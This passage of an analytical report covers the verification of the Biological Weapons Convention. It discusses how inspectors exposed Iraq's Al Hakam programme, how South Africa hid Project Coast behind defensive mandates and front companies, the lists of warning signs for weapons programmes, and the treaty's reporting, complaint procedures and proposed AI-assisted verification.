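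Other sources give slightly lower figures. The Middle East Policy Council puts the shipment at 39 tons. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that 17 tonnes were in question, which would be consistent with Iraq importing 39 and having 22 left. On either set of figures, more than two-fifths of what Iraq had bought was unaccounted for. The Council also notes that the medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while the usual packages hold 100 to 500 grams.

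Evidence from the plant supported the accounts. Kraatz-Wadsack reports that design features of Al Hakam's equipment contradicted the claim that the equipment was for making animal feed. UNMOVIC later recommended that inspection teams include specialists in civilian industries, because someone who knows how to make single-cell protein can tell whether a plant's design, staff and budget suit that product, and a weapons expert might not be able to.

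The Commission also relied on help from outside Iraq. The 1994 review drew on information from supporting governments, according to a UN text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Companies that had sold equipment to Iraq helped the Commission test Iraq's later statements. Iraq claimed that a vaccine production line it had moved to Al Hakam had never worked properly, and cited its complaints to the supplier. Information from the supplier indicated that the dispute was about the building and that the line itself worked.

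Inspectors confronted Iraq with the evidence on growth medium in early 1995. The United Nations reported in June that Iraq had offered to settle the biological questions only after the Commission agreed to close all its other files. The Commission refused to treat the matter as settled, and on 1 July Iraq admitted producing agents at Al Hakam.

### What the inspections needed

The inspectors had proved most of their case on production before Hussein Kamel defected. Iraq admitted production five weeks before he left, after the imports had made its denial hard to sustain. It admitted having weapons, and production at Daura and Al Fudaliyah, only after he had gone. The government also released a large collection of documents on 20 August. Rolf Ekéus, the Commission's chairman, met Kamel in Jordan after those admissions and obtained useful information. Kamel's departure therefore seems to have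 had its first effect by making Iraq fear what he would say.

Iraq's admission of weapons came a little over four years after its first denial, although the Commission had far greater powers than any inspectorate that states have seriously considered for the biological convention. The Commission could designate any site for inspection, and Resolution 707, which the UN Security Council (1991) adopted unanimously in August, required Iraq to answer questions "fully completely and promptly". Sanctions, including an oil embargo, gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors, and few countries suspected of cheating on a treaty would be under comparable pressure.

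Still, some of the delay was avoidable. The first biological team arrived four months after the resolution, which gave Iraq time to clean its sites. Inspectors took few samples at Daura before 1995, and later tests found traces of anthrax on equipment there, although senior Iraqi officials denied producing anthrax at the plant. A team with broader expertise might also have rejected the feed story sooner. The four-year delay was therefore partly due to the difficulty of inspecting biological plants and partly because no one had much experience of doing it.

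UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq "could not completely hide its biological weapons programme" from such an intrusive system. This seems fair, although inspectors could never verify all the quantities. Iraq had destroyed its weapons without supervision, in breach of the resolution, and had kept few records. It later said it had filled 157 bombs. By March 2003, after Iraq had dug up more fragments, inspectors had accounted for 128 of those bombs.

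Kraatz-Wadsack argues that monitoring from 1995 to 1998, with a resident team and unannounced visits, deterred Iraq from resuming prohibited biological work. No evidence has emerged of such work at the monitored sites in those years, but sanctions and a collapsing economy may have contributed as much as the monitoring. UNMOVIC says only that inspections combined with sanctions "may have been a deterrent".

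### Al Hakam after the war

From 1991, Iraq used the feed and insecticide work at Al Hakam to protect the plant. The Survey Group reports that Taha briefed Saddam on the conversion in April 1991, within weeks of the ceasefire resolution. She later told the Group that the purpose was "to cover the equipment". Mahmud Bilal, who had coordinated work on the weapons, called the civilian projects a "100% cover story" and said Iraq had kept Al Hakam for a possible future programme. Both spoke after Saddam's government had fallen, so they no longer had to defend its story, though they may have wanted to please their questioners.

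According to Bilal, an economic study done after Iraq adopted the cover story estimated the country's legitimate need for single-cell protein at 70 tonnes a year, while Al Hakam could make only kilograms. In response, Iraq began enlarging the plant in 1993, which made the civilian explanation more believable but also increased the site's potential for weapons work. A former technician told the Survey Group that staff could have switched the insecticide line to anthrax within about a week if they had had a suitable strain.

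The insecticide was a real product, and Al Hakam made about 40 tonnes of it a year from 1992. Farmers found it awkward to use, and Nasir Hindawi, a microbiologist who had advised the weapons programme, said it was not profitable, but Taha and one of her colleagues thought it had been well received. A visitor could therefore have seen the product, the production line and the workers, and still learned little about why Iraq had chosen to make insecticide there.

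The Survey Group concluded that Iraq meant to preserve its ability to make biological weapons and return to them later. It found no direct evidence that Al Hakam had produced agents for weapons after 1991. Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision in 1996, and inspectors had the air-handling system at Daura permanently disabled. Research on single-cell protein and biological insecticide continued until 2003 at an agricultural centre in Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Some of the centre's scientists had helped Al Hakam, and the research maintained skills that a weapons programme could have used. However, the Group found no evidence that the research was a cover for anything.

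## How South Africa used a defensive programme and private companies

South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in November 1975, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Unlike Iraq, it was therefore a full party throughout its weapons programme, Project Coast, which the armed forces started in 1981 and officially ended in 1995. The programme was small. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, concluded that the programme made agents mainly to assassinate individuals and control crowds. They found no sign that it made any agent except a tear gas on a large scale for weapons.

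South African officials told their own country's investigators that Coast was defensive, and were still saying so two years after apartheid ended. Soviet and Iraqi officials made the same claim about their military work on germs, but to foreigners.

### The threat and the mandate

P. W. Botha, a former defence minister who came to power in 1978, believed that the white minority government needed a "total strategy" to survive. It faced protests, strikes and the armed wing of the African National Congress at home, and its troops had intervened in Angola in 1975 against Soviet-backed Cuban forces. NTI's *South Africa Biological Overview* reports that the government feared Soviet forces might use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons against South African soldiers. This fear gave the government a reason for protective work.

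Major General N. J. Nieuwoudt set up the programme with help from Wouter Basson, an army doctor who travelled to Taiwan and the United States to gather information. Basson became project leader under the surgeon general, the head of the military medical service. Doctors were a natural choice to organise defence against poison. But in the same year, Basson also founded a medical battalion that supported special forces on secret operations in neighbouring countries, according to Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026). He was running a programme with a protective mandate while working closely with soldiers who might want poisons for purposes other than defence.

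Researchers disagree about whether Coast began as a defensive programme. NTI describes it as ostensibly defensive but says it had offensive features from the outset. In *Verification and Transparency*, Rappert, Tandwa and Gould list a defensive capability among the programme's primary aims, alongside crowd control and assassination. Gould and Folb conclude that the main motive was to deal with political opponents inside the country. They cite a military doctrine that accepted chemical warfare "on a proactive basis to ensure the survival of the state".

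The dates support Gould and Folb's account. By their chronology, the army began training troops in defence only in 1988, seven years after the programme started and the same year South Africa agreed to leave Angola. An army that urgently feared Soviet gas would hardly have waited so long to train its troops, although it may have had some protective equipment earlier.

Officials had also been interested in chemical attack before Coast began. NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview* quotes a 1977 report by J. P. de Villiers, who ran a government body called the Chemical Defence Unit. He recommended using a non-lethal chemical on guerrilla bases just before soldiers attacked them. In an army manual from the same decade, he suggested that even lethal chemicals might be useful against internal enemies, because he thought the Geneva Protocol did not expressly forbid this use. Coast therefore seems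 to have had mixed aims from the start, with protective work developing more slowly than the rest.

### Private companies with one customer

The military set up Delta G Scientific in 1982 to work on chemicals and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, near Pretoria, to work on biology. It presented both as private companies that did contract work for industry. According to NTI, this helped it recruit good scientists and buy materials while many countries restricted trade with South Africa.

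Delta G had about 120 staff at its height, and its laboratories and plants cost about 30 million rand. Roodeplaat cost about 40 million rand to build and equip, plus 10 million a year to run, and employed 70 people, 40 of them scientists and technicians. It did some work on cattle vaccines, so its cover was partly true. Some of its scientists came from South Africa's respected veterinary institutes. Because the country already had these institutes and has many animal diseases, another laboratory in the same field would not have looked strange.

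Other companies worked on protection. Protechnik dealt with protective equipment, and the military set up Systems Research and Development partly to test protective gear. NTI reports that Systems Research and Development also produced small quantities of standard chemical warfare agents. This alone proves little, since the company may have needed the agents to test the gear against them.

*South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould 2005), a doctoral thesis based on more than 50 interviews and a large collection of military documents, describes many other private companies that supported the main ones. The table compares the five purposes that Gould and Folb list for Coast with what Gould, NTI and the two earlier authors together report about the results.

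| Purpose | Result |
|---|---|
| Chemicals for crowd control | Large amounts of tear gas and street drugs |
| Research on offensive and defensive warfare | A search for poisons that doctors could not trace, and some work on antidotes |
| Offensive weapons for operations | Small amounts of agent and devices for killing individuals |
| Training troops in defence | Begun in 1988 |
| Protective clothing | Development and testing by separate companies |

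Only the last two purposes are plainly protective. The antidotes are harder to classify. Stiaan Wandrag, who worked on them at Roodeplaat, described his job as defensive. He said the antidotes were for important people, members of the security forces and South African agents who might be exposed to poison. The first two groups needed protection from an enemy. An agent might need it from an enemy or from a poison he was carrying to a victim, and Wandrag could have done the same work in either case.

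### Deception inside the government

A management committee approved Coast's work and controlled its budget. Its members included the defence force's chief of staff, the chief of staff for intelligence, the surgeon general and Basson, according to *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, part of the final report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which investigated the crimes of the apartheid years. The surgeon general and Basson were doctors, but the surgeon general managed the project and Basson led it. The other two held posts that required no knowledge of poisons or microbes, so the committee had little independent expertise to question proposals.

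The TRC's investigators had the same difficulty in 1998. They had research reports from Delta G and Roodeplaat but could not work out what the experiments meant until Peter Folb, a professor of pharmacology, joined them. A general with a full agenda and a two-page summary would probably not have understood the experiments either.

The committee also received little information that it could question. Gould found that the minutes of its meetings recorded only what members thought necessary to show that they had financial control. Basson himself wrote the reports on Coast for senior politicians, including those used to brief President F. W. de Klerk in 1990 and President Nelson Mandela in 1994. These and other military papers were often vague. Few people inside the programme knew its full extent either, because the military compartmentalised the work. None of the former defence force heads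 Gould interviewed could convincingly explain why Coast had concentrated on assassination devices, tear gas and street drugs.

Basson may not have fooled them all. Gould thinks the documents were probably vague on purpose, so that both writer and reader could later deny knowledge. The TRC left open whether Basson and his colleagues had ignored the surgeon general and the committee or whether the committee members were complicit. Under a defensive mandate, officers who knew nothing had no reason to ask about work that sounded proper, and those who knew something could say they had approved only defence.

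The programme kept its finances secret as well as its research. Basson bought equipment and materials through smugglers, former soldiers and companies abroad, and an ordinary audit could have exposed these suppliers. But secrecy also made it hard to tell whether a high price was inflated or necessary. The TRC put the cost at tens if not hundreds of millions of rand, judged the research "pedestrian, misdirected, ineffectual and unproductive", and concluded that several of those involved had enriched themselves. The larger figure is more likely, since the two main laboratories cost 70 million to build and three years of Roodeplaat's running costs would bring the total to 100 million. In the early 1990s, the military transferred Roodeplaat to private shareholders, who then sold it back to the government, which closed it down.

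Officials still called the programme defensive after the government that created it had lost power. In 1996 the surgeon general, Daniel Knobel, and a National Intelligence Agency official told TRC staff in a top-secret briefing that South Africa's chemical and biological capability had been defensive and no longer existed. Knobel had managed Coast since 1988. The TRC had reasons to doubt this account, including a list of activists who had apparently been poisoned, but it had no documents to contradict it.

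In January 1997 the narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy, and investigators then found, by chance, four trunks of Coast papers at the home of one of his associates. Later that year Jan Lourens, a scientist who had designed assassination devices for Coast, applied to the TRC for amnesty and explained how the programme worked. The TRC held public hearings in June and July 1998. The government had asked for closed hearings, arguing that the evidence could help others make weapons and could harm relations with countries that might have assisted the programme. The TRC refused, but it let a government lawyer attend to prevent the release of dangerous information. The concern about helping others make weapons was legitimate, but the government could have given the same reason if it had only wanted to avoid embarrassment.

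### Why a limit on scale would have caught little

Because assassins need so little poison, Project Coast made most of its agents in amounts that a vaccine or mask laboratory might also keep. An inspector who looked only for excessive quantities would have found few such cases. The programme did make tear gas, Ecstasy and methaqualone, a sedative sold on the street as Mandrax, in bulk. Officials said the drugs were for controlling crowds. The one-tonne limit in the later Chemical Weapons Convention would not have applied to any of these products.

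A small amount of bacteria could also endanger more than one person. Pieter Botes, a regional commander in a secret military assassination unit, testified that in 1989 he ordered subordinates to put cholera bacteria into the water supply of a refugee camp in Namibia. According to NTI, the bacteria came from Roodeplaat. The attempt apparently failed.

The content of the research was much better evidence of its purpose than the quantities were. Gould found from Roodeplaat's technical reports that its scientists were looking for agents that could be given secretly and not detected after the victim's death. A defensive programme might study such agents to learn how to detect them, but Roodeplaat's scientists wanted them to remain undetectable. The devices that Lourens designed were equally strong evidence. The protective exemption does not cover weapons, so even one device designed to poison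 someone with a toxin would breach Article I. Outsiders would have needed access to the reports or the workshop to apply these tests.

Gould argues that South Africa's membership of the Biological Weapons Convention helped make Coast hard to detect. The treaty did not stop Coast's founders in 1981, but it influenced how they organised the programme, which they designed to escape detection both abroad and at home. If she is right, the treaty had the perverse effect of weakening internal oversight. A government that must hide a programme from other countries also has to hide it from most of its own officials, including auditors, scientists and ministers who might have objected. However, the government was also poisoning its opponents, and would have wanted secrecy even without a treaty.

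### What Washington and London knew

Gould's evidence suggests that the United States had enough information to know that Coast existed, but she finds no American attempt to have it closed until 1993, shortly before South Africa's first democratic election. She attributes the delay to political expediency. During the Cold War, South Africa was fighting Soviet allies in Angola, at first with American encouragement. The timing also suggests that Washington worried more about who would inherit the programme than about what the apartheid government was doing with it. NTI reports that officials in Pretoria shared this worry and did not want to pass such weapons to a government elected by the black majority.

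The American and British governments had complained about one incident before then. In January 1992, some Mozambican soldiers died or fell ill after an apparent chemical attack near the South African border. The South African military blamed the African National Congress and sent a medical team led by Basson to investigate. A secret report by South Africa's intelligence service blamed the military, and the American and British governments then sent a protest that hinted at the same conclusion. NTI recounts the attack almost as a fact but also says that no definitive evidence of South African chemical attacks has appeared, so the cause remains in dispute. The protest fits Gould's account, since complaining about one attack is different from demanding an end to the programme.

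De Klerk ordered the dismantling of Coast in 1993, partly because of Western pressure. No outside body checked that the military had destroyed all its agents. Gould and Folb also cite documents showing that when South Africa signed the Chemical Weapons Convention that year, officials intended to hide the production and stockpiling of tear gas and to evade the rules on destruction. In 2003, South Africa sent a delegation to Baghdad to advise Iraq on how to disarm verifiably.

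South Africa's later openness under the Biological Weapons Convention has been limited. Rappert and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews with civil servants, professional bodies and campaign groups, and found that many accepted this. They conclude that other countries' trust in South Africa's commitment to the treaty had little to do with a full account of Coast. By contrast, the preface to Gould and Folb's 2002 study attributed the country's leading role in the treaty talks to its transparency. The later argument is more convincing, because the extent of the programme and the number of its victims were still unclear in 2022. If governments trust a country that has disclosed so little, their trust is poor evidence of what its laboratories are doing.

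### The cases against Basson

Basson refused to apply for amnesty, and his trial in the Pretoria High Court began in October 1999. The charges included murder, conspiracy, drug offences and fraud. The prosecutor, Anton Ackermann, accused Judge Willie Hartzenberg of bias and asked him to step down, but Hartzenberg refused. On 11 April 2002, he acquitted Basson of all charges, finding that the prosecution had not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. In allAfrica, Wilmot James blames the prosecution's failure on legal mistakes, political caution and problems with evidence.

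The fraud charges show how weak supervision can later protect the person who was poorly supervised. According to a press report that Daily Maverick cites, the judge reasoned that there was no case to answer because nobody in the old army had suspected Basson of fraud. But his superiors had asked so few questions that their lack of suspicion was weak evidence of his innocence. The acquittal means the criminal allegations against Basson remain unproven, but it did not decide whether South Africa had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. Gould and Folb found that it had.

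The professional case has lasted much longer. The Health Professions Council, which regulates South African doctors, received complaints about Basson in about 2000. In December 2013 its disciplinary panel found him guilty of unprofessional conduct. The four charges were for producing drugs and tear gas on a large scale, loading tear gas into mortar bombs for use in Angola, supplying sedatives for kidnapping prisoners, and distributing suicide capsules to special units. Basson argued that he had acted as a soldier, not a doctor, but the panel held that military orders did not release him from medical ethics. The question matters for Coast as a whole because the programme had gained much of its respectability from its place in the medical service.

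The panel never decided the penalty. The South African Medical Association, to which some panel members belonged, had signed a petition on what the penalty should be. The North Gauteng High Court explained in May 2019 that membership alone did not disqualify them, but that they should have disclosed that they did not share the petition's view. Medical Brief reports that the court had ruled that two of the three panel members should have withdrawn, and that the Constitutional Court later rejected the council's attempt to appeal.

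The council planned to resume the case in 2024, but Basson asked the High Court to stop it permanently because the events were more than forty years old. The court refused in 2026. Venter's *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson's request to halt disciplinary proceedings* reports that the court found too little evidence that a hearing would harm him unfairly and held that the council should decide the case. Al-Ahed News' *Apartheid-Era Doctor Loses Bid to Halt Disciplinary Case* adds that the court later refused him leave to appeal, but the article gives the wrong year for his acquittal, so it deserves some caution. Basson, who is 75, still practises as a cardiologist in Cape Town and will lose his registration if the council finds him guilty again.

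## Telling protective programmes from weapons programmes

South Africa's programme came to light largely because the narcotics police happened to arrest its leader. Intelligence services want a more reliable way to detect such programmes. In 1993, the year after Russia admitted to the Soviet programme, an American and a Russian agency each listed signs that might reveal a biological weapons programme to an outsider.

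### Lists of warning signs

The American list came from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center. Leitenberg reprints it in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The list compares about forty features of a weapons facility with the matching features of a legitimate one, under five headings: funding and personnel, buildings and security, technical matters, safety, and the flow of materials through the plant.

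Several of the pairs arise because a drug company has to keep contamination out of its product, while a weapons plant has to keep its microbes in. The drug company therefore filters incoming air and keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, whereas the weapons plant filters outgoing air and keeps the pressure inside lower. Other pairs concern money and materials. A weapons plant may have more funding and use more raw material than its output accounts for, and it may sell nothing.

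The table covers seven of the features in the list. The last column is inferred from the defensive work that military laboratories are known to do.

| Feature | Weapons facility | Legitimate facility | Military biodefence laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Military | Private or non-military | Military |
| Air pressure | Keeps microbes in | Keeps contamination out | Keeps microbes in |
| Aerosol test chamber | Yes | No | Often |
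| Commercial products | None | Yes | Usually none |
| Animal tests | Aimed at killing | Aimed at protecting | Aimed at protecting |
| Raw materials | Do not match output | Match output | Should match output |
| Equipment for filling weapons | Yes | No | No |

A biodefence laboratory looks like a weapons facility on the first four features on the list. Leitenberg thinks the list distinguishes reasonably well between a weapons plant and a pharmaceutical or other commercial site, which is the comparison its compilers made. It is much less useful when a government admits to military work on germs and calls it protective.

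The list would also have given mixed results for the programmes now known. At Iraq's Al Hakam plant, heavy security and unexplained raw materials would have counted as warnings, but the poor safety equipment, which did reassure inspectors, would have counted in Iraq's favour. South Africa's Roodeplaat laboratory passed for a private company. A weapons plant also does not need a conspicuous budget. Koblentz reports that the Pentagon built its experimental germ factory in Nevada for only $1.6 million.

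Two later American lists added little. One included the professions a weapons programme employs, such as microbiologists and veterinarians, but thousands of universities, hospitals and companies employ them too. The same list included microbes that do not occur naturally in the area. Leitenberg points out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, certainly holds such microbes and probably guards them closely.

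The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service lists twelve signs of a biological weapons programme. They include training troops to use biological weapons, secret medical research, laboratories at either of the two highest containment levels, and outbreaks of dangerous diseases unusual for the region. Fermenters are a sign if one holds more than 50 litres or all of them together hold more than 200. Other signs include vaccine stocks larger than peacetime needs, equipment for studying aerosols, and recruiting specialists with experience of biological weapons and protection against them.

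Leitenberg calls this list "superindicative" because it describes a large and ambitious programme with everything at its maximum, including an accidental outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk. He says the Soviet programme would always have matched it. But a small programme like South Africa's would have shown few of the signs, since it did not train an army to fight with germs or build a large plant to grow them.

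An ordinary biodefence laboratory would show several of these signs. The US Army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick has high containment, experts in protection and microbes not native to Maryland. Edgewood has chambers for studying aerosols. Any country that stores smallpox vaccine in case of attack holds more than it needs in peacetime. Many vaccine makers would also exceed the fermenter limit. The Russian figure for a single vessel is 50 litres, while under the American list fermenters count as large only above 500 litres.

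Such lists are therefore most useful for deciding where to ask questions. A mismatch between raw materials and output is probably the best sign on either list, because inspectors can count supplies and the staff of a protective programme have no reason to lose track of them. An imbalance of this kind, in imported growth medium, exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme.

### Mistaken accusations and missed programmes

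The Sunshine Project's 2001 accusation against the German army's medical laboratories shows how easily outsiders can mistake protective work for weapons work. The group made four charges. One concerned antibiotic-resistance genes added to the bacterium that causes tularemia, a disease of animals and people. Another was that research on botulinum toxin included details of how to prepare large quantities. The group also argued that vaccine research was offensive, because an army that used germs would have to vaccinate its own troops first. Finally, it described the laboratories' collections of microbes as stocks from which they could grow weapons.

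Leitenberg rejects the charges about vaccines and collections because they would apply to almost every country that does biodefence. He thinks the other two depended on why the work was done. In the tularemia case, the strain came from a Swedish defence laboratory, which cleared the Germans. Its two resistance genes also pointed to ordinary research. One was an incomplete leftover from earlier laboratory work and may no longer have functioned. The other helped the bacteria keep a fluorescent marker that researchers use to see them. An attacker would also have gained little from the resistance, because doctors prefer other antibiotics for the disease.

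The history of the strain was good evidence because others could check it with the Swedish laboratory. But Leitenberg also relies on Sweden's reputation, saying nobody has ever claimed its laboratory did offensive work. That is the circular reasoning he regretted in his own 1970 study. If the same strain had come from a Soviet institute, many people would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

Governments with large intelligence services have done little better. In May 2002 John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". He offered no evidence. Carl Ford, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, explained that officials had chosen the word "effort" because "program" would suggest something much more substantial than they had seen. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that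 Cuba had the "capacity and capability" for such research. Leitenberg observes that the same is very likely true of every country in Europe. By March 2004 Bolton had conceded that some of the reporting came from sources of "questionable access, reliability, and motivation", though he still called Cuba a threat.

Fidel Castro replied to the original charge by declaring Cuba's institutions open. That October, a group organised by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research body, spent three days visiting nine sites. The visit neither supported the charge nor cleared Cuba. The group stressed that it was not conducting an inspection, and it saw only five of the eleven institutes that Cuba had listed in its submissions to other parties, including two of the four with high-containment laboratories. Leitenberg guesses that the other four sites were the least likely to hide anything.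 But one of them was at a naval hospital, which the group had asked to see because a leaked Pentagon report had named it as suspect.

The United States has also faced suspicion. Cuba has accused it of germ attacks for decades, though observers outside Cuba regard the claims as fraudulent. Leitenberg believes that Chinese officials think the United States still has an offensive programme. One Chinese military specialist supported this view with a statement attributed to Hans Mark, a senior Pentagon official, that does not appear in the interview cited as its source.

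Real weapons programmes went unproved for years. Western governments suspected the Soviet Union after Sverdlovsk in 1979 but had no inside account of Biopreparat until 1989. Iraq kept up its denials for four years while inspectors were in the country. Whether the suspicions were true or false, outsiders had evidence that fitted two explanations and no agreed way to find out which was correct.

### The yearly reports

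The Biological Weapons Convention's main tool for reducing such doubts is the yearly exchange of reports called confidence-building measures, which nobody checks.

The biodefence form covers facilities that devote a "substantial" proportion of their resources to this work, and each government decides what counts as substantial. Suppose a national laboratory employs 2,000 people and 40 of them, or 2 per cent, study aerosols of dangerous microbes for the defence ministry. The government could reasonably leave the laboratory out. If the same 40 people worked in a building of their own, the government would have to report it. The threshold saves paperwork for universities that have one small defence contract, but it also favours putting a small defence unit inside a larger institution, which is the arrangement that best suits concealment. Many Soviet medical institutes had one to three closed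 laboratories inside an otherwise open building.

Participation is uneven. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, SIPRI, 2026) cites figures from the treaty's support unit showing that 136 of the 189 parties sent at least one report between 2020 and mid-2025. Only 60 reported every year, and 35 had never reported since the exchange began in 1987. The study attributes most of the gaps to staff shortages and frequent changes of personnel. The information has to come from ministries of health, defence, agriculture and science, and a small government may have only one official to collect it.

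If that is right, a missing report is weak evidence of a country's intentions. A submitted report does not prove much either, since the Soviet Union sent false ones from the first year. The reports are more useful as a record that others can compare with later discoveries. The three large American aerosol chambers embarrassed the United States partly because it had left them out of its reports.

Much of this record is closed to the public. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 parties had reported in 2025, and 74 of them restricted access to their reports. Journalists and independent researchers can read only the other 39, which come from about a fifth of the membership. Other governments can read the restricted reports, but independent researchers first raised many of the questions about American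 biodefence.

### Consultation and complaint

A government that doubts another's compliance can seek consultations under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. Under procedures agreed at the 1986 and 1991 review conferences, any party can call a formal meeting of all members. The members can hear both sides and ask for documents, but they cannot send inspectors. They decide by consensus, so the accused country can block a finding against itself.

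Cuba called the first such meeting in 1997, claiming that an American aircraft had dropped a crop pest on the island. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to signal his position to another plane. The British chairman reported that no definite conclusion was possible because of the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a state can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. A separate procedure lets the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but not the suspected development of weapons in a laboratory.

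Russia used both articles in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that Ukrainian laboratories with Pentagon funding were developing biological weapons. The money came from a programme that grew out of American efforts to secure dangerous materials after the Soviet collapse. The United States and Ukraine said it paid for disease surveillance and safer storage. Russia called a meeting under Article V, which took place in Geneva in September and ended without consensus. In October it complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed that a commission of the Council's fifteen members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution would have failed even without the three vetoes, because it needed nine votes to pass.

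Russia's accusation used true facts. The laboratories held dangerous microbes, as veterinary and public health laboratories must in a country with anthrax and other animal diseases, and an American defence agency helped pay for them. Military funding is the first sign on the American list of 1993. But Russia lacked evidence of anything that a protective or peaceful purpose could not explain, such as excessive quantities or a device for spreading an agent.

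The Council's vote stopped the proposed investigation but did not produce an independent finding that other governments could cite in Ukraine's defence. Such a finding would have helped Ukraine, although a commission that included Russia would hardly have been independent. The dispute continues, and CBW Events reports that in August 2026 Russia was still pressing for its proposal on military laboratories overseas to be considered as an addition to the confidence-building measures.

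### The protocol of 2001

The parties came closest to creating an inspectorate in the 1990s, when they were negotiating a protocol. Early in 2000, Pearson and Sims saw a "clear political will" to finish it before the 2001 review conference (*Preamble*, 2000). Many of its 23 articles were largely settled by then, though the preamble alone still had about twenty passages in square brackets, which marked text not yet agreed. The protocol would have required states to declare their main biodefence sites, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. An international staff would have paid short visits to a random selection of declared sites, and could have investigated a specific suspicion if member states approved.

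On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol, even with changes to its wording. His government had three main objections. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because the sites that could make weapons are too numerous and too much like legitimate ones. Visits would also expose the secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies. Finally, the protocol might weaken Western controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

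Supporters of the protocol answered that nobody had promised certain detection. Regular visits would force a cheating state either to hide its work at undeclared sites, which is expensive and risky, or to keep up a false story in front of specialists. They said that hosts could protect secrets by covering equipment and limiting access to documents, as they may during OPCW inspections. Trial inspections had also provided practical experience. Leitenberg lists fifteen countries, from Brazil and Iran to Switzerland, that reported on trials at their own facilities between 1993 and 2000. An American agency made more limited visits, but the government did not publish the results.

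Iraq's record partly supports the first American objection. Inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, and they still took years to expose Al Hakam. But they did expose it, because Iraq had to keep explaining the same plant to inspectors who came back. The Soviet cover might also have been harder to maintain if foreign biologists had visited the Biopreparat institutes every few years from 1975, though the military plants would have stayed closed unless someone demanded an investigation.

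The worry about secrets came in good part from the threat-assessment projects, which the press had not yet disclosed. The United States was right that export controls were in dispute. Some developing countries hoped the protocol would loosen them, and NTI describes transfer controls as still deeply contested in the talks of August 2026.

### Invited visitors and national reviewers

Without a protocol, some governments have opened their laboratories voluntarily. In 2013 France invited experts from other parties to examine how it implemented the treaty, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg later reviewed one another. In 2016 Germany showed foreign experts around its armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich. Georgia did the same in 2018 at the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory in Tbilisi. Russia, which had accused the laboratory of weapons work, declined to take part.

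The host of such a visit chooses the site, the date and usually the guests. The visit can therefore clear up an honest misunderstanding, but a government with something to hide would show its guests a different building. The Georgian case also suggests that visits do little to persuade an accuser who benefits from the accusation, though they may still help persuade others. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) calls such reviews "verification-adjacent" and proposes adding a permanent technical body that could assess disputed laboratories. That would remove some of the host's control if the body could choose which sites to visit.

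National reviewers can examine more secret work than foreign inspectors, because a government may give its own reviewers clearances that it would deny to foreigners. In the best-known example, Canada set up the Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee in 1990, after an inquiry into its defence research in the late 1980s. The committee's members are scientists from outside the government. They visit the military's laboratories and training sites, question the staff and publish a yearly report on whether the work is defensive and safe.

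Canada's review committee goes beyond the American arrangement for the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, where officials of the sponsoring department judge compliance with the treaty. It also includes people who can understand the experiments and have no stake in the programme, which is what South Africa's management committee most lacked. Foreign governments still have to trust that the committee sees everything. The model works because the Canadian government wants it to, and a state like the Soviet Union could have set up a similar committee to help hide its weapons programme.

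### The working group and the proposal for AI verification

The working group that the parties created in 2022 has compliance and verification on its agenda, but it is unlikely to produce an inspectorate. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, the draft report under discussion in December 2025 recommended another open-ended working group on the subject. If the parties agreed to this in Geneva, they would start more negotiations, and any inspections would still be years away.

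Even that much is uncertain. The December 2025 session ended without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and the group had to add a session in February. By the end of August 2026, the parties had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But delegations may withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the open passages include some of the hardest, such as the role of consensus in the new bodies. India wants any verification arrangement to apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner".

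The group's mandate expires after its December 2026 session. The chairman has warned that some decisions may need to take effect at the 2027 review conference. Otherwise, they could be delayed until the next one, in 2032.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification ...". Few details have followed. Smith and colleagues found in March 2026 that nobody had yet used AI even to help with the convention's yearly reports, and described the larger ideas for detecting weapons programmes as mostly untested.

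A modest use of AI would be to help officials assemble their own reports. A language model could extract laboratory details from scanned forms in several languages and flag facilities listed last year but missing this year. A more ambitious system would look for signs of cheating. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests comparing reports with budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. If a busy laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, or its equipment orders jumped, the system would alert a human analyst, and a government could then ask for an explanation under Article V. The article proposes a voluntary one-year trial using the submitted reports and public data.

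These are largely the old warning signs, though the system would collect them faster. One of the later American lists already included a fall in publications. A laboratory may also stop publishing because its funding ended or its director retired, so analysts would face the same ambiguity as before, perhaps in many more cases. The system would also flag the most activity in countries that publish the most. A government that hides its programme would contribute little data and, Giordano adds, could adapt the same algorithms to evade the monitoring.

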